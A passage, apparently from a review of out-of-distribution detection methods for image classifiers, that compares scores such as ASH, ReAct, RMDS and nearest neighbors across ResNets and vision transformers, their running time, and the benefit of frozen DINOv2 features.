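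The ImageNet recommendations apply to ResNets. ASH and ReAct, which limits unusually large feature entries, did much worse on vision transformers than on ResNets, while RMDS did better. Krumpl and colleagues also advise against relying on scores such as ASH for a ResNet trained with strong regularization, and recommend nearest neighbors, RMDS or Gram instead because they depend less on the exact size of the activations.

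Scoring time can also affect the choice. Zhang and colleagues found that softmax and the largest logit added almost nothing to the network's running time, while ASH, nearest neighbors and CIDER could be orders of magnitude slower. Much of this slowdown may depend on the code, since Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbors added only a few milliseconds per photograph.

When the budget is limited, using a large pretrained network may help more than a new loss. Zhang and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features and compared it with a vision transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet labels. The DINOv2 model did better at classification and on every near-OOD and far-OOD test. It was pretrained on far more data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the losses, but someone who can download the network doesn't have to repeat that pretraining.
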